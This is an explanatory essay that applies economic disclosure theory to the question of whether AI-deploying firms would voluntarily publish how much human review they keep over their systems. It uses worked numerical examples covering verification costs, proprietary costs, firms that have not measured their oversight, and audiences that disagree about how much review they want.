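# Would firms voluntarily reveal how much human oversight they keep over AI? Disclosure theory and the evidence

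## The unraveling argument and what a firm could reveal about human oversight

Companies that run AI systems generally know how closely their staff supervise those systems, and outsiders do not. A bank, for example, can count how many of its automated loan decisions an employee looked at before the letters went out, but an applicant sees only the letter. Disclosure theory is the part of economics that studies such cases, where one side has information the other wants and can choose whether to share it. Its best-known result, called unraveling, is that under fairly strict conditions nearly everyone shares the information, even those with poor news, because the audience takes silence as a sign of something worse.

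Human oversight of AI looks like a natural case for the theory. If customers or regulators care whether people supervise a firm's AI, will the firm tell them how much supervision there is, even if no law requires it to?

### Four firms

Suppose four firms sell the same AI service, such as automated insurance claims handling. People review 80 percent of the AI's decisions before they take effect at one firm, and 60, 40 and 20 percent at the others. Buyers pay $1 for each percentage point of review they expect to get. They know the four figures but not which firm has which. Each firm can publish its own figure with proof or stay silent, but it cannot publish a false one.

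If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average, which is 50 percent, and pay every firm $50. The 80 percent firm loses $30 by staying silent and the 60 percent firm loses $10, so both publish. The firms still silent have 40 and 20 percent, so buyers now expect 30 percent and pay them $30 each. The 40 percent firm was better off when everyone was silent, but it now gets $40 if it publishes and $30 if it doesn't, so it publishes too. Only the 20 percent firm is left, and it earns $20 whether or not it publishes, because buyers can work out its figure.

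The rounds are a way of following the reasoning, and firms do not have to move in this order. The result holds because two firms with different figures cannot both stay silent. Buyers would pay both the same price, based on the average of their figures, so the firm with the better figure would earn more by publishing.

### Where the argument comes from

Viscusi described the process in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (1978), using examples from labor markets. In a "lemons" market, buyers cannot tell good from bad and pay for the average, so the best sellers are tempted to leave. Certification gives them an alternative, and Viscusi observed that it "unravels from the top down". In *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, Grossman and Hart (1980) asked what a bidder for a company should have to tell that company's shareholders.

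Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, then generalized the result to a seller of any product. He imagines a box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. If the seller puts no number on the box, a sensible buyer concludes that it is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six. By the same logic, a firm that announces that people review "at least 40 percent" of its AI's decisions has in effect announced 40 percent. Grossman also showed that even a monopolist reveals everything when buyers reason this way. This is relevant to new products, which may have only one seller for a while.

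Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called this kind of situation a persuasion game. A salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each, but may not misreport any. Milgrom also had in mind regulated firms persuading their regulators. His proof does not use the rounds, and the four firms can illustrate it. Each firm can always prove its true figure, so none will accept less than that figure is worth. Those minimum payments are $80, $60, $40 and $20, or $200 in all. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so they also pay $200 in all. Because the total equals the sum of the minimums, each firm gets exactly what it would have got by publishing, and none gains by hiding.

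Milgrom also found another outcome, in which the buyer decides in advance to ignore whatever the salesman reports and the salesman, knowing this, reports nothing useful. He set it aside as unnatural because a real buyer would hardly ignore precise and relevant information. This outcome seems more plausible for human oversight, since a firm has little reason to measure how much oversight it keeps if customers never ask.

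### What the argument assumes

The result depends on five conditions.

1. Firms cannot lie. They may be silent or vague, but a false figure is impossible or too risky. Jin, Luca and Martin, in a column for VoxEU, give the example of a restaurant with a B for hygiene. Truth-in-advertising laws deter it from claiming an A, so its real choice is between admitting the B and keeping quiet.
2. Proof is free. Grossman contrasts a seller who says there are ten oranges in a box, which anyone can check, with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "People review 80 percent of decisions" might be close to the oranges if the firm keeps good logs. "Meaningful human oversight" is closer to the doctor.
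3. Buyers know that the firm has the figure. If a firm may simply never have counted, its silence has an innocent explanation. Milgrom acknowledged that his model takes this condition to an extreme, since his buyer can detect any concealment.
4. Everyone ranks the figures the same way. All the buyers in the example prefer 80 percent to 60. A buyer who thinks that human review mostly slows things down would not.
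5. The audience notices silence and draws the conclusion. This step is the skeptical inference. It takes a buyer who asks why a firm has published nothing and who has some idea of what other firms do. Laboratory subjects often fail at it.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in their review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, count eight assumptions, partly by dividing these more finely and partly by adding others, such as the assumption that rival sellers do not react strategically to each other. They note that the failure of any one could stop the unraveling, and economists have since built models around several of these failures. Evidence from ordinary markets also gives reason to doubt that firms would disclose fully. Janssen and Roy (2011), in *Strategic Disclosure and Signaling of Product Quality with Price Competition*, write that voluntary disclosure "hardly occurs", even where sellers have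 cheap and credible ways to do it. Jin, Luca and Martin, by contrast, find that it occurs in many industries but is far from complete.

The first condition to consider on Dranove and Jin's list is that quality has a single, well-defined dimension. Human oversight fails this condition almost by definition.

### What a firm would be disclosing

The human-oversight level of an AI system is how much of its work people review, approve or can stop. It was a single number in the four-firm example, but in practice it has at least four parts: the share of decisions that people review, the time a reviewer spends on each, the number of staff per system, and whether those staff have the authority to stop the system or undo what it did.

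These measures can easily rank firms differently. If the 80 percent firm and the 20 percent firm each handle 10,000 decisions a day with ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts, each reviewer at the 80 percent firm must review 800 decisions a day, at 36 seconds each, while each reviewer at the 20 percent firm reviews 200, at 144 seconds each. A buyer who saw only the share reviewed would confidently rank the 80 percent firm higher and might be wrong.

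Reviewers' power to stop an AI system is a separate matter. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn of arrangements in which people can approve a system's actions but cannot meaningfully intervene. They recommend that reviewers have authority to pause a workflow, revoke the system's access to tools or roll back its actions. They also list figures that a firm should track, including approvals per hour, time spent per item and how often reviewers overrule the system. A firm could publish almost any of these. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that a person's position in the process matters, because someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details.

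Even the share of decisions reviewed, the simplest of these figures, is ambiguous. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. The system with more human review needed the extra review just to be as reliable as the other.

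Another candidate is the intervention rate, meaning how often a person steps in while the system works. This rate can rise while manual approval falls, so oversight can look stronger by one measure and weaker by the other. Data on Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic and supervised by its users, show this pattern. The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reports that new users let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that share grows as users gain experience, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns against 5 percent for beginners.

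In August 2026 Anthropic went further and made an automated check the standard setting in place of most permission requests, as it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. It cited research, some of it by third parties, suggesting that this is safer than how a typical user responds to such requests. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But if Anthropic is right, a safer system can have a lower figure for human approval, which makes it harder to agree on the ranking that unraveling depends on.

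None of these figures shows whether the people catch mistakes. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes a randomized study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI tool. As the researchers lowered the tool's reliability in steps from 90 percent to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent, and only 12.5 percent of them volunteered that the tool had got worse. It was a laboratory task, and more than a third of the participants were still in training, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a clinic. Still, a physician looked at every case, which counts as 100 percent oversight by the measure in the four-firm example. Reid and colleagues propose testing reviewers more directly by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many they find.

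A firm can choose which figures to publish, and Milgrom's paper suggests how it might choose. In a variant of his persuasion game, the buyer can absorb only some of the salesman's data. In equilibrium the salesman reports the most favorable pieces, and the buyer assumes that whatever is missing is no better than the worst piece reported. Applied to AI, an insurer with many hurried reviewers would publish the share of decisions they review and leave out the seconds they spend on each. A buyer can discount for the omission only if they know that the second figure exists. Dranove and Jin point to research on compulsory disclosure showing that a firm that has to publish one dimension of quality may improve that one and cut back on the rest. Voluntary disclosure of a single popular figure probably carries the same risk.

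### Who is listening

Customers are the audience in the four-firm example, and business customers, at least, seem to be asking about human oversight. Gurtu (2026), in *'Human-in-the-Loop' is the industry's most comfortable lie*, writes that corporate buyers have learned to look for the phrase "human-in-the-loop" before they approve an AI purchase. Gurtu has a commercial interest because he runs a company that sells AI software, but he complains that vendors' assurances are often empty, and few vendors would make that up about their own industry.

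Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on November 19, 2026 for automated decisions, including hiring. If a recruiter sees an AI-generated score, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision. To rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence of how much time the recruiter had, what else the recruiter looked at, and whether the recruiter had authority to disagree. This evidence covers components of the human-oversight level but not the share of decisions reviewed.

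Investors are a third audience. Milgrom's paper includes a simple model in which good news about a company raises its share price, so a firm whose investors value careful supervision would gain by proving that it supervises carefully. But investors could also read a high figure as a sign of high labor costs. Rivals would see the figure too, and a firm may hesitate to show them how it runs its operations. Rivals' own disclosures also affect what a firm does. In the example, the 40 percent firm was worse off staying silent because the 80 and 60 percent firms had disclosed. A firm cannot easily publish one figure for customers and another for everyone else, so it has to weigh all these reactions together.

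The answer matters because firms have reasons to cut supervision. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that too much oversight reduces the time saved by handing work to AI, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers mostly judge their systems on speed, accuracy and throughput while treating human oversight as a separate matter. A firm that trims its review staff can therefore undercut one that does not, and the two may look identical from outside. If unraveling worked, customers and regulators could tell them apart without mandatory reporting, and the more careful firm would be rewarded for its oversight.

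*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which applies the work of Grossman and Milgrom to AI firms, is less hopeful. It argues that as more people use AI, firms have an incentive to maximize the cues that make them seem trustworthy rather than trustworthiness itself. "Human in the loop" is one such cue, and it costs almost nothing to print. By the logic of Grossman's apples, a buyer should assume the phrase means that a human reviewed only one decision, unless the firm gives a number.

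## Models of silence: verification costs, trade secrets and firms that do not know

Proving how much human oversight a firm keeps over AI costs money, because the firm has to keep records and usually pay an outsider to check them. Publishing the figure also reveals it to rivals, and some firms have no figure to publish. Economists have added each of these obstacles to the disclosure model since the early 1980s, and in each version some firms stay silent even though buyers interpret silence correctly.

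### When proof costs money

The simplest model of silence adds a fixed cost of disclosure, which a silent firm avoids. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, studied sellers who face this cost, and the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia applied the idea to company managers in 1983.

In the earlier example, people review 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of decisions at the four firms, and buyers pay $1 per percentage point. Suppose that proof now costs $15 per customer. If no firm publishes, each gets $50. The 80 percent firm publishes because it would keep $65 after paying for proof. The other three now average 40 percent, so the 60 percent firm also publishes, keeping $45 instead of $40. Buyers then value the remaining two firms at $30 each. The 40 percent firm would keep only $25 if it published, so it and the 20 percent firm stay silent.

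A different charge stops the chain at a different place:

| Cost of proof per customer | Firms that publish | What buyers pay a silent firm |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 | 80, 60 and 40 percent | $20 |
| $10 to $20 | 80 and 60 percent | $30 |
| $20 to $30 | 80 percent | $40 |
| Over $30 | None | $50 |

Suppose a firm's value to buyers is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and proof costs c. A firm at the disclosure threshold T does equally well by publishing or staying silent. Publishing gives it T − c, and silence gives it T/2, the average value of the silent firms, which lie between 0 and T. Setting these equal gives T = 2c. If proof costs 0.15, firms below 0.30 stay silent and buyers value them at 0.15. Once the cost reaches 0.5, even the best firm has no reason to publish.

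Whether a disclosure cost keeps firms silent depends on its size relative to the differences between them. If buyers know that every firm reviews between 70 and 80 percent of decisions, a $5 charge is enough to silence all of them. If the figures could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, the same charge silences only the bottom tenth. So in an industry where everyone supervises AI in much the same way, silence is not very alarming. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of the field, also finds that firms disclose more often when they know much more than the market does, though he adds that equally sensible models predict the opposite. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarizes another of Verrecchia's results, that more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure because withholding it does a firm more damage.

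The four firms have a second stable outcome at a cost of $15. If buyers assume that only the worst firm would keep quiet, silence is worth $20, and the 40 percent firm would rather publish and keep $25. Which outcome occurs depends on what buyers expect. Smith proves in a set of Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, that no firm does worse in the quieter of two such outcomes. In this example, the 40 percent firm gets $30 instead of $25, and the 20 percent firm gets $30 instead of $20. Firms therefore have some reason to encourage buyers to see silence as normal.

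Disclosure may not be worth its cost. Buyers pay the four firms the same total however many of them publish, so the $30 that the top two spend on proof comes out of profits. Jovanovic concluded that markets produce too much disclosure, and that governments should subsidize sales made without disclosure rather than make it compulsory. He warned that this conclusion depends on special features of his model, especially the assumption that firms cannot lie. The four-firm example also holds each firm's oversight fixed, whereas real firms choose how many reviewers to employ and may choose differently depending on whether anyone can see the number.

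Two parties may know about the same system, such as a bank and the company that sold it the software. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that when disclosure is costly, under some conditions, one party's disclosure substitutes for another's, and an audience can end up worse off with more informed parties. The bank and the vendor may each leave the reporting to the other.

### What rivals learn

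Suppose an insurer publishes that people review 20 percent of its claims decisions. A competitor can estimate what the insurer spends on reviewers, infer that its AI is reliable enough to run mostly alone, and conclude that it could cut its own review staff. The profit the insurer loses as a result is its proprietary cost. Verrecchia's 1983 model treats this loss as a fixed amount, so the algebra above still applies, with c as lost profit instead of an auditor's fee. The loss may shrink as the information ages. Zhu points out in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a slide presentation on the paper, that the threshold then falls too, which could explain why companies report some figures late. For example, a firm that withholds its current review rate might publish the rate from two years ago.

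A fixed amount is a crude assumption, because the damage depends on how high the figure is. Smith suggests asking whether good news for the firm is also good news for its competitors. If the firm mainly wants to impress customers who value oversight, its good news is a high figure. Potential competitors would learn from it that the business needs a lot of staff, which would discourage them from entering. The firm has no reason to hide the figure from anyone, and unraveling can proceed. If the firm mainly wants to impress investors, its good news may be a low figure, because reviewers are expensive. That is also good news for potential competitors with a similar system, so the firm has to weigh a higher share price against more competition.

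By this reasoning, a firm that has cut most of its reviewers has a better trade-secret argument for silence than one that employs many. This does not hold if the valuable secret is how the firm organizes its reviews, but a firm can publish a percentage without explaining its methods.

The threat of competition gives a firm less reason to stay silent when competitors are likely to arrive anyway. Darrough and Stoughton (1990), in *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game*, considered one established firm and one possible entrant. In Smith's summary, the firm discloses when entry is cheap or the market already looks promising, because the entrant will probably come regardless and disclosure can please investors. When entry is expensive or prospects look poor, the firm may withhold news that could persuade the entrant to come. A claims-handling tool that any startup could build on a rented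 AI model seems to fit the first case, while a service that needs a fleet of vehicles and a permit in every city is closer to the second.

Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model has outcomes in which firms disclose only moderate news. To illustrate, suppose the four firms now care only about investors, who pay $1 for each percentage point of decisions that the AI makes without review. Publishing would earn the 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent firms $20, $40, $60 and $80. Suppose also that a competitor will enter against any firm that it expects to leave at least 70 percent of decisions unreviewed, and that entry costs that firm $40. The 20 percent firm would then keep only $40 if it published. It does better to stay silent along with the 60 and 80 percent firms, because investors pay a silent firm about $47 and the competitor stays away. Only the 40 percent firm publishes, so investors cannot tell the firm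 with the least review from the firm with the most. Full disclosure is also a stable outcome if investors assume the worst about silence.

For firms that already compete with each other, the incentive to disclose depends on how they compete. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, compared markets where two firms choose how much to produce with markets where they choose prices. The results on private cost information apply here because reviewers' wages are a production cost. When firms choose quantities, a firm that reveals low costs leads its competitor to expect high output and produce less, which helps the firm. When they choose prices, the competitor expects a price cut and lowers its own price, which hurts the firm. Darrough found that firms competing on price would seldom disclose when their products are close substitutes. Smith notes that price competition better describes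 markets where firms can easily change how much they produce. That sounds like most AI software, so vendors of interchangeable AI services have a particular reason to hide how cheaply they supervise them.

Economists disagree about whether more competition leads to more disclosure. Verrecchia's survey finds that papers about possible entrants tend to conclude that it does, while papers about existing competitors tend to conclude that it does not. Laboratory evidence suggests that disclosure also depends on whether the information applies to the whole industry. In *Voluntary disclosure under imperfect competition*, an experiment in which two firms choose quantities, participants disclosed bad news about industry-wide costs and withheld good news, but they did not behave this way with news about their own firm's costs. An insurer would therefore be expected to keep quiet about needing fewer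 reviewers if the reason is an improvement in the AI model that the whole industry rents, because that is good news about industry-wide costs.

Smith warns that these models' predictions are very sensitive to their assumptions and therefore hard to test. This also makes it easy for a firm to use "it would help our competitors" as an excuse for not disclosing. The claim is informative only if the firm can say which competitor would act on its oversight figure, and how.

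### Firms that have not counted

A firm may also be silent because it has no figure. Ronald Dye introduced this possibility in 1985, and Jung and Kwon developed it in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). Publishing is free in their model, but buyers do not know whether a firm has the information, and a firm without it cannot prove that it has none.

Suppose again that values run evenly from 0 to 1, and that a firm knows its value with probability p. Firms that know their value publish if it is above the threshold T. The silent group then has two parts. Firms that do not know make up a share 1 − p of all firms and are worth 1/2 on average. Firms that know and are hiding make up a share pT and are worth T/2 on average. Buyers pay a silent firm the average of the whole group:

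[(1 − p)/2 + pT²/2] / [(1 − p) + pT]

A firm exactly at the threshold must get the same from publishing, so this average equals T. Multiplying out gives pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0, and the solution is

T = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If three firms in four know their value, p is 0.75 and T is 1/3. A firm that knows people review 30 percent of its decisions stays silent, and buyers pay it as though the figure were 33 percent. Half of the silent firms do not know their figure, and the other half are hiding it. The slides of a Duke University (2025) course on disclosure models describe this as the "benefit of doubt". Even when 99 firms in 100 know their value, those below about 9 percent can still hide.

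Firms that really do not know their level of oversight average 50 percent but receive only $33, because buyers suspect them of hiding something. They therefore have a strong reason to start counting. A firm that secretly counted could publish a good result and stay silent about a bad one, which would earn it about $56 on average, or $22 more than it gets by not knowing. In this model, a firm that can count cheaply has no good reason not to, so buyers ought to become suspicious of any large firm that says it has no figures.

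A firm's ignorance is more plausible for some measures than for others. Smith thinks the model is an odd fit for company earnings, because managers must know something about them. Firms would likewise know something about the share of decisions reviewed if the work passes through software that logs approvals. Whether reviewers were paying attention is much harder to measure, and a firm could honestly not know.

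Requiring firms to keep review logs would therefore help even without a duty to publish them. If buyers know that every firm has the figure, p is 1, the threshold drops to zero, and the original argument works again. A voluntary promise to keep logs would have a similar effect if outsiders could confirm it. Cheaper evidence is less clearly beneficial when firms decide how much evidence to collect. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) finds that, in that case, the audience is better off when certification costs something than when it is free.

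*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang 2019) gives the related example of a hedge fund that shows investors its recent returns but not its earlier ones. Investors do not know when the record began, so they cannot be sure they have seen all of it. A firm could similarly publish its intervention rate only for the years after a bad one.

Jung and Kwon also identified a way to catch firms that hid what they knew. If a newspaper reports that an insurer's reviewers barely look at claims, and the insurer responds at once with figures showing that the reviews are not quite as cursory as reported, it probably had those figures all along.

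### Costs that outsiders cannot see

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, October 2026) combines these models. Each firm knows both its value x and its own cost of disclosure c, and outsiders know neither. A firm discloses if x − c is at least what it would get by staying silent. If the cost is the same for every firm, this is the fixed-charge model. If the cost is zero for some firms and infinite for others, it is the model of firms that may not know, because a firm with no figure cannot publish one.

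The paper gives an exact condition under which unraveling still occurs. With the worst possible value set at zero, an outcome with full disclosure exists if and only if x − c is never negative, meaning that no firm's cost exceeds the gap between its own value and the worst value. Any positive flat cost fails this test because the worst firm's gap is zero.

Disclosure can still be complete if the cost of proof rises with the oversight level. Suppose that proof costs the 80 percent firm $15 as before, but costs the 60 percent firm $10, the 40 percent firm $5 and the 20 percent firm nothing. The 80 percent firm publishes first. The 60 percent firm then keeps $50 by publishing and would get $40 by staying silent, so it publishes too. The 40 percent firm would keep $35 by publishing and get $30 by staying silent, so it also publishes, and every firm's level is revealed. This pattern of costs is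 plausible for human oversight, because a firm that claims a lot of review needs an auditor to confirm it, while a firm that admits to having very little will be believed without one.

Full disclosure may not happen even when it is possible. Bertomeu and colleagues test whether silent firms could persuade buyers to read silence more favorably. In their test, a firm announces which types of firm gain from staying silent, and buyers check whether that is true. Full disclosure fails this test if there is any outcome with some silence. Among the four firms facing a flat cost of $15, for example, the 40 percent firm could tell buyers that silence means "40 or 20". Buyers could believe it because exactly those two firms would gain from being read this way.

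The paper also shows that all firms may disclose even when disclosure is costly, contrary to a common belief that any cost produces some silence. If extremely bad values are common enough, buyers judge silent firms so harshly that every firm pays a small cost to disclose. This result could matter where accidents are catastrophic, because the harm from an unsupervised system has no fixed limit, even though the share of decisions reviewed cannot fall below zero.

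Bertomeu and colleagues tested the model on 19,060 yearly observations of whether companies issued earnings forecasts. Managers issued many forecasts of bad news, which a single threshold rules out. The estimated cost of disclosure averaged 1.8 standard deviations of earnings, with a spread of 4.0. Taken literally, those numbers imply that in about a third of cases the manager gained something from disclosing, apart from any effect on the share price. The estimates for earnings forecasts do not carry over to human oversight, but the variation in costs probably does. If firms' costs differ this much, some firms with weak oversight will publish their figures and some with strong oversight will not, so a buyer can learn less from any one firm's silence.

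### When silence can lead to a lawsuit

Disclosure can benefit a firm by protecting it from lawsuits. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, study a firm whose value shifts between high and low over time. The firm must pay to prove good news but can admit bad news for free. If it hides bad news, the news may come out anyway, and the firm may then have to pay a penalty. One of their examples is the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of a diabetes drug.

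If the threat of a penalty makes firms likely to admit bad news, silence becomes a sign that nothing is wrong. But firms with bad news can also stay silent, so silence is never fully reassuring. Marinovic and Varas find that a firm with bad news therefore admits it only some of the time.

The four firms give a simplified version. Suppose proof still costs the other firms $15, while the 20 percent firm can admit its figure for free but expects to lose $15 in court if it hides it. If it always admitted the figure, buyers would know that a silent firm was the 40 percent firm and would pay it $40. The 20 percent firm could then stay silent and keep $25 after the expected penalty, more than the $20 it gets by admitting its figure. In equilibrium, it admits the figure two times in three. Buyers then pay a silent firm $35, so the 20 percent firm expects $20 whether it admits its figure or stays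 silent.

The threat of a lawsuit also reduces the reward for good oversight. It raises the value of silence from $30 to $35, so the 60 percent firm gains only $10 instead of $15 by proving its figure. If the penalty rises to $30, one possible outcome is that the 20 percent firm always admits its figure, the 60 and 40 percent firms both stay silent, and buyers pay those two $50 each. The 60 percent firm then has no reason to spend $15 on proof. Marinovic and Varas do not regard this as a failure, because silence is now informative and firms save money. They suggest that strict liability rules may be an efficient way to inform the market, particularly where the information is commercially sensitive.

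This applies to human oversight only if the law leads firms to expect to pay for hiding weak supervision, not just for the accident that followed. A firm that fears lawsuits may also stop keeping records that would prove what it knew, and buyers would again face firms that have not measured their own oversight. Marinovic and Varas add to their model a whistle-blower who earns a reward for exposing concealment and concentrates on firms that have performed poorly and been silent for a long time. An employee who reviews AI decisions all day could be such a whistle-blower even without logs.

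### Middling firms and small firms

In the fixed-charge model, buyers pay the 40 percent firm and the 20 percent firm the same $30. This overpays the 20 percent firm and underpays the 40 percent firm, but the bigger problem is that neither has much reason to improve. If the 20 percent firm doubled its review, buyers would not notice and would still pay $30. If the 40 percent firm halved its review, it would save on wages and lose no revenue until buyers discovered the cut. Disclosure rewards oversight only above the threshold, so customers of firms below it cannot influence how much human review they get unless they can observe it some other way.

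Firm size matters as well, because much of the cost of proof does not depend on the number of customers. Suppose an audit costs $150,000 and buyers think any review rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. A firm with 100,000 customers pays $1.50 per customer, so it stays silent only if its review rate is below 3 percent. A firm with 10,000 customers pays $15 per customer and stays silent below 30 percent. A firm with 2,000 customers would pay $75 per customer and would never publish its rate, even if people reviewed every decision.

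A buyer should therefore be very suspicious of a large company that publishes nothing about its human oversight of AI, but should conclude almost nothing when a small company does the same. Buyers who judge both the same way will be unfair to careful small firms and too generous to careless large ones.

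## Models of silence: customers who disagree about human oversight

Costs, rivals and missing records can keep firms silent even when every buyer wants more human oversight, but some buyers want less. An online retailer that uses AI to approve small refunds may want an answer in seconds and see a human reviewer as a delay.

Suppose every buyer thinks like this retailer and pays $1 for each percentage point of decisions that the AI makes without review. The 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent firms are then worth $80, $60, $40 and $20. If nobody publishes, each gets the average, $50, so the 20 and 40 percent firms publish. Buyers now value the two silent firms at $30 each, and the 60 percent firm publishes to get $40. Only the 80 percent firm stays silent, so a regulator who read silence as a sign of weak supervision would inspect the firm with the most human review.

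Unraveling also occurs if every buyer wants a moderate amount of review, say 50 percent, and pays less the further a firm is from it. If firms review 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent, the 40 and 60 percent firms publish. Buyers then know that a silent firm has either 20 or 80 percent, and since they value these two equally, neither firm gains by saying which it is. Buyers learn what each firm is worth to them without learning how much oversight the silent firms keep.

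In both cases the audience agrees on how to rank the firms, and the firms know the ranking. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) points out that the classic argument assumes a firm would rather reveal its information than be grouped with others, and that this assumption fails in many settings. It fails, for example, when a firm's audience might want either more oversight or less.

### When a firm does not know what its audience wants

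Bond and Zeng (2022), in *Silence is safest*, study firms that dislike risk and are unsure of their audience's preferences. Suppose firms' levels of human oversight, h, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The audience is equally likely to pay h or 1 − h, and the firm does not know which. If all firms are silent, the audience expects a level of 0.5 and pays 0.5 whatever its preference. A firm with h = 0.9 that publishes its level gets either 0.9 or 0.1.

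Publishing also yields 0.5 on average, so a firm that did not mind risk would be indifferent between publishing and silence. A loss hurts a risk-averse firm more than an equal gain helps it, and economists often represent this by taking the square root of each payment. Publishing is then worth (√0.9 + √0.1)/2, or about 0.63, while silence is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so the firm stays silent. A firm with h = 0.1 faces the same gamble and also stays silent.

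Bond and Zeng explain in *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that doubt about what the audience wants does not stop unraveling unless firms also dislike risk. Suppose the chance that the audience wants oversight is 60 percent instead of 50. Publishing then yields 0.4 + 0.2h on average, which rises with h. If firms care only about the average, the firm with h = 0.9 publishes first, because it expects 0.58 instead of 0.5.

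In the even-handed example every firm can stay silent because silence carries no risk. Silence carries some risk when the silent firms' average is away from the middle. Suppose three of five firms review 90 percent of decisions, one reviews 60 percent and one reviews 10 percent. If only the 60 percent firm publishes, the silent firms average 0.7, so the audience pays a silent firm either 0.7 or 0.3, which is worth 0.69 by the square-root measure. The 60 percent firm gets 0.6 or 0.4 by publishing, which is worth 0.70, so it publishes. Publishing is worth only 0.63 to each of the others, so they stay silent. Bond and Zeng find more generally that firms with extreme information stay silent and those in between disclose.

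They also find that firms disclose less when they are more risk-averse, and more when their audience is. Silence leaves the audience uncertain, which a risk-averse audience dislikes. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system might therefore get more information from sellers than a shop choosing a chatbot.

The firm's attitude to risk is harder to guess. A vendor that depends on one large contract has good reason to be cautious. A startup whose backers expect most of their investments to fail may prefer a gamble. In that case the result reverses, because the firms with the most and the least review have the most to gain from publishing. The model also fits poorly when a firm deals with a single customer, since the firm can ask what that customer wants. The model is more convincing for a statement on a website, which customers, investors, regulators and reporters can all read.

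### Telling one audience or telling everyone

Bond and Zeng conclude that firms disclose less when rules require all disclosure to be public. In the example, a firm allowed to talk to each buyer separately can first find out what that buyer wants. Unraveling then runs as usual if the buyer values oversight and in reverse if the buyer values speed, and the buyer ends up fully informed in both cases.

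This leaves the firms worse off. Before it knows which buyer it will meet, the 0.9 firm again faces a gamble between 0.9 and 0.1, and it would prefer the 0.5 that comes with general silence. A rule that firms must tell everyone whatever they tell one buyer restores that silence, though its purpose may be to spread information.

The United States has a rule of this kind for investors. Since October 2000, Regulation Fair Disclosure has required a company that privately discloses material information to promptly give it to the whole market. According to Duke University's *Selective Private Disclosure* (2023), private disclosure to a favored few is still common in financial markets.

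Making a claim in public can help or hurt, depending on whether the audience can check it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studied claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify. It showed that the presence of one audience can either keep a speaker honest with another or undermine communication between them. A vendor might tell a hospital that people check nearly everything its AI does and tell investors that it needs hardly any staff, but it would have to choose one story if it addressed both together.

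*Lobbying with two audiences* (Koessler, 2008) compares public and private communication when claims are provable. In the simple class of games it studies, a speaker who reveals everything in public also does so in private. A speaker may reveal everything in private but not in public, and is then always better off speaking in public.

This suggests that a slogan such as "human in the loop" is probably more trustworthy when all of a firm's audiences hear it together, whereas a firm may disclose a review rate backed by logs only in a confidential sales document. If so, a company that has published nothing may still have told its largest customers a good deal, while the applicants and patients the AI makes decisions about remain uninformed.

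### Good news that starts a price war

Differences among buyers can matter even when buyers don't want opposite things. In *Strategic Information Disclosure*, Hotz and Xiao (2006) model a market in which nobody dislikes quality but some buyers care about it more than others. Two sellers stand at opposite ends of a street, and buyers live along it and dislike traveling. The street represents any other feature on which tastes differ. For an AI service, it could be the software a buyer already uses, which makes one vendor easier to adopt than the other. Each seller has high or low quality with equal probability, knows the other's quality, and can prove its own for free.

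Some buyers are "quality-lovers", who pay more for better quality, while others are "quality-satisficers", who mainly want it to be good enough. Suppose the lovers mostly live near firm B and the satisficers near firm A, and both firms have high quality. If both publish their quality, buyers see two equally good products, and the firms have to compete on price for every buyer. If only B publishes, buyers assume A's quality is average. The lovers then lean toward B, the satisficers are content with A, and both firms can charge more.

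In an example using Hotz and Xiao's formulas, using the vendor at the far end of the street costs a buyer $10 in inconvenience, the lovers value high quality $8 more than low quality, and production is free. If both firms publish, each charges $10 and earns $5 per buyer in the market. Now suppose the share of lovers rises steadily from zero next to A to 100% next to B. By staying silent, A can charge $11.83 and earn about $5.60 per buyer. B also gains, charging $13.17 and earning about $6.93.

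If the two kinds of buyer were mixed evenly along the street, A would earn only about $4.36 by staying silent, so it would publish. It begins to prefer silence when lovers make up about 79 percent of the buyers next to B and 21 percent of those next to A. Past that point, A stays silent whether its quality is high or low, so buyers learn nothing from its silence.

For example, one vendor's claims-handling AI might work with hospital software, and another's with software for online shops. Both vendors might have people review most decisions. The vendor serving online shops could still choose not to disclose this, because disclosure would put it in a price war for customers who are happy with less human review.

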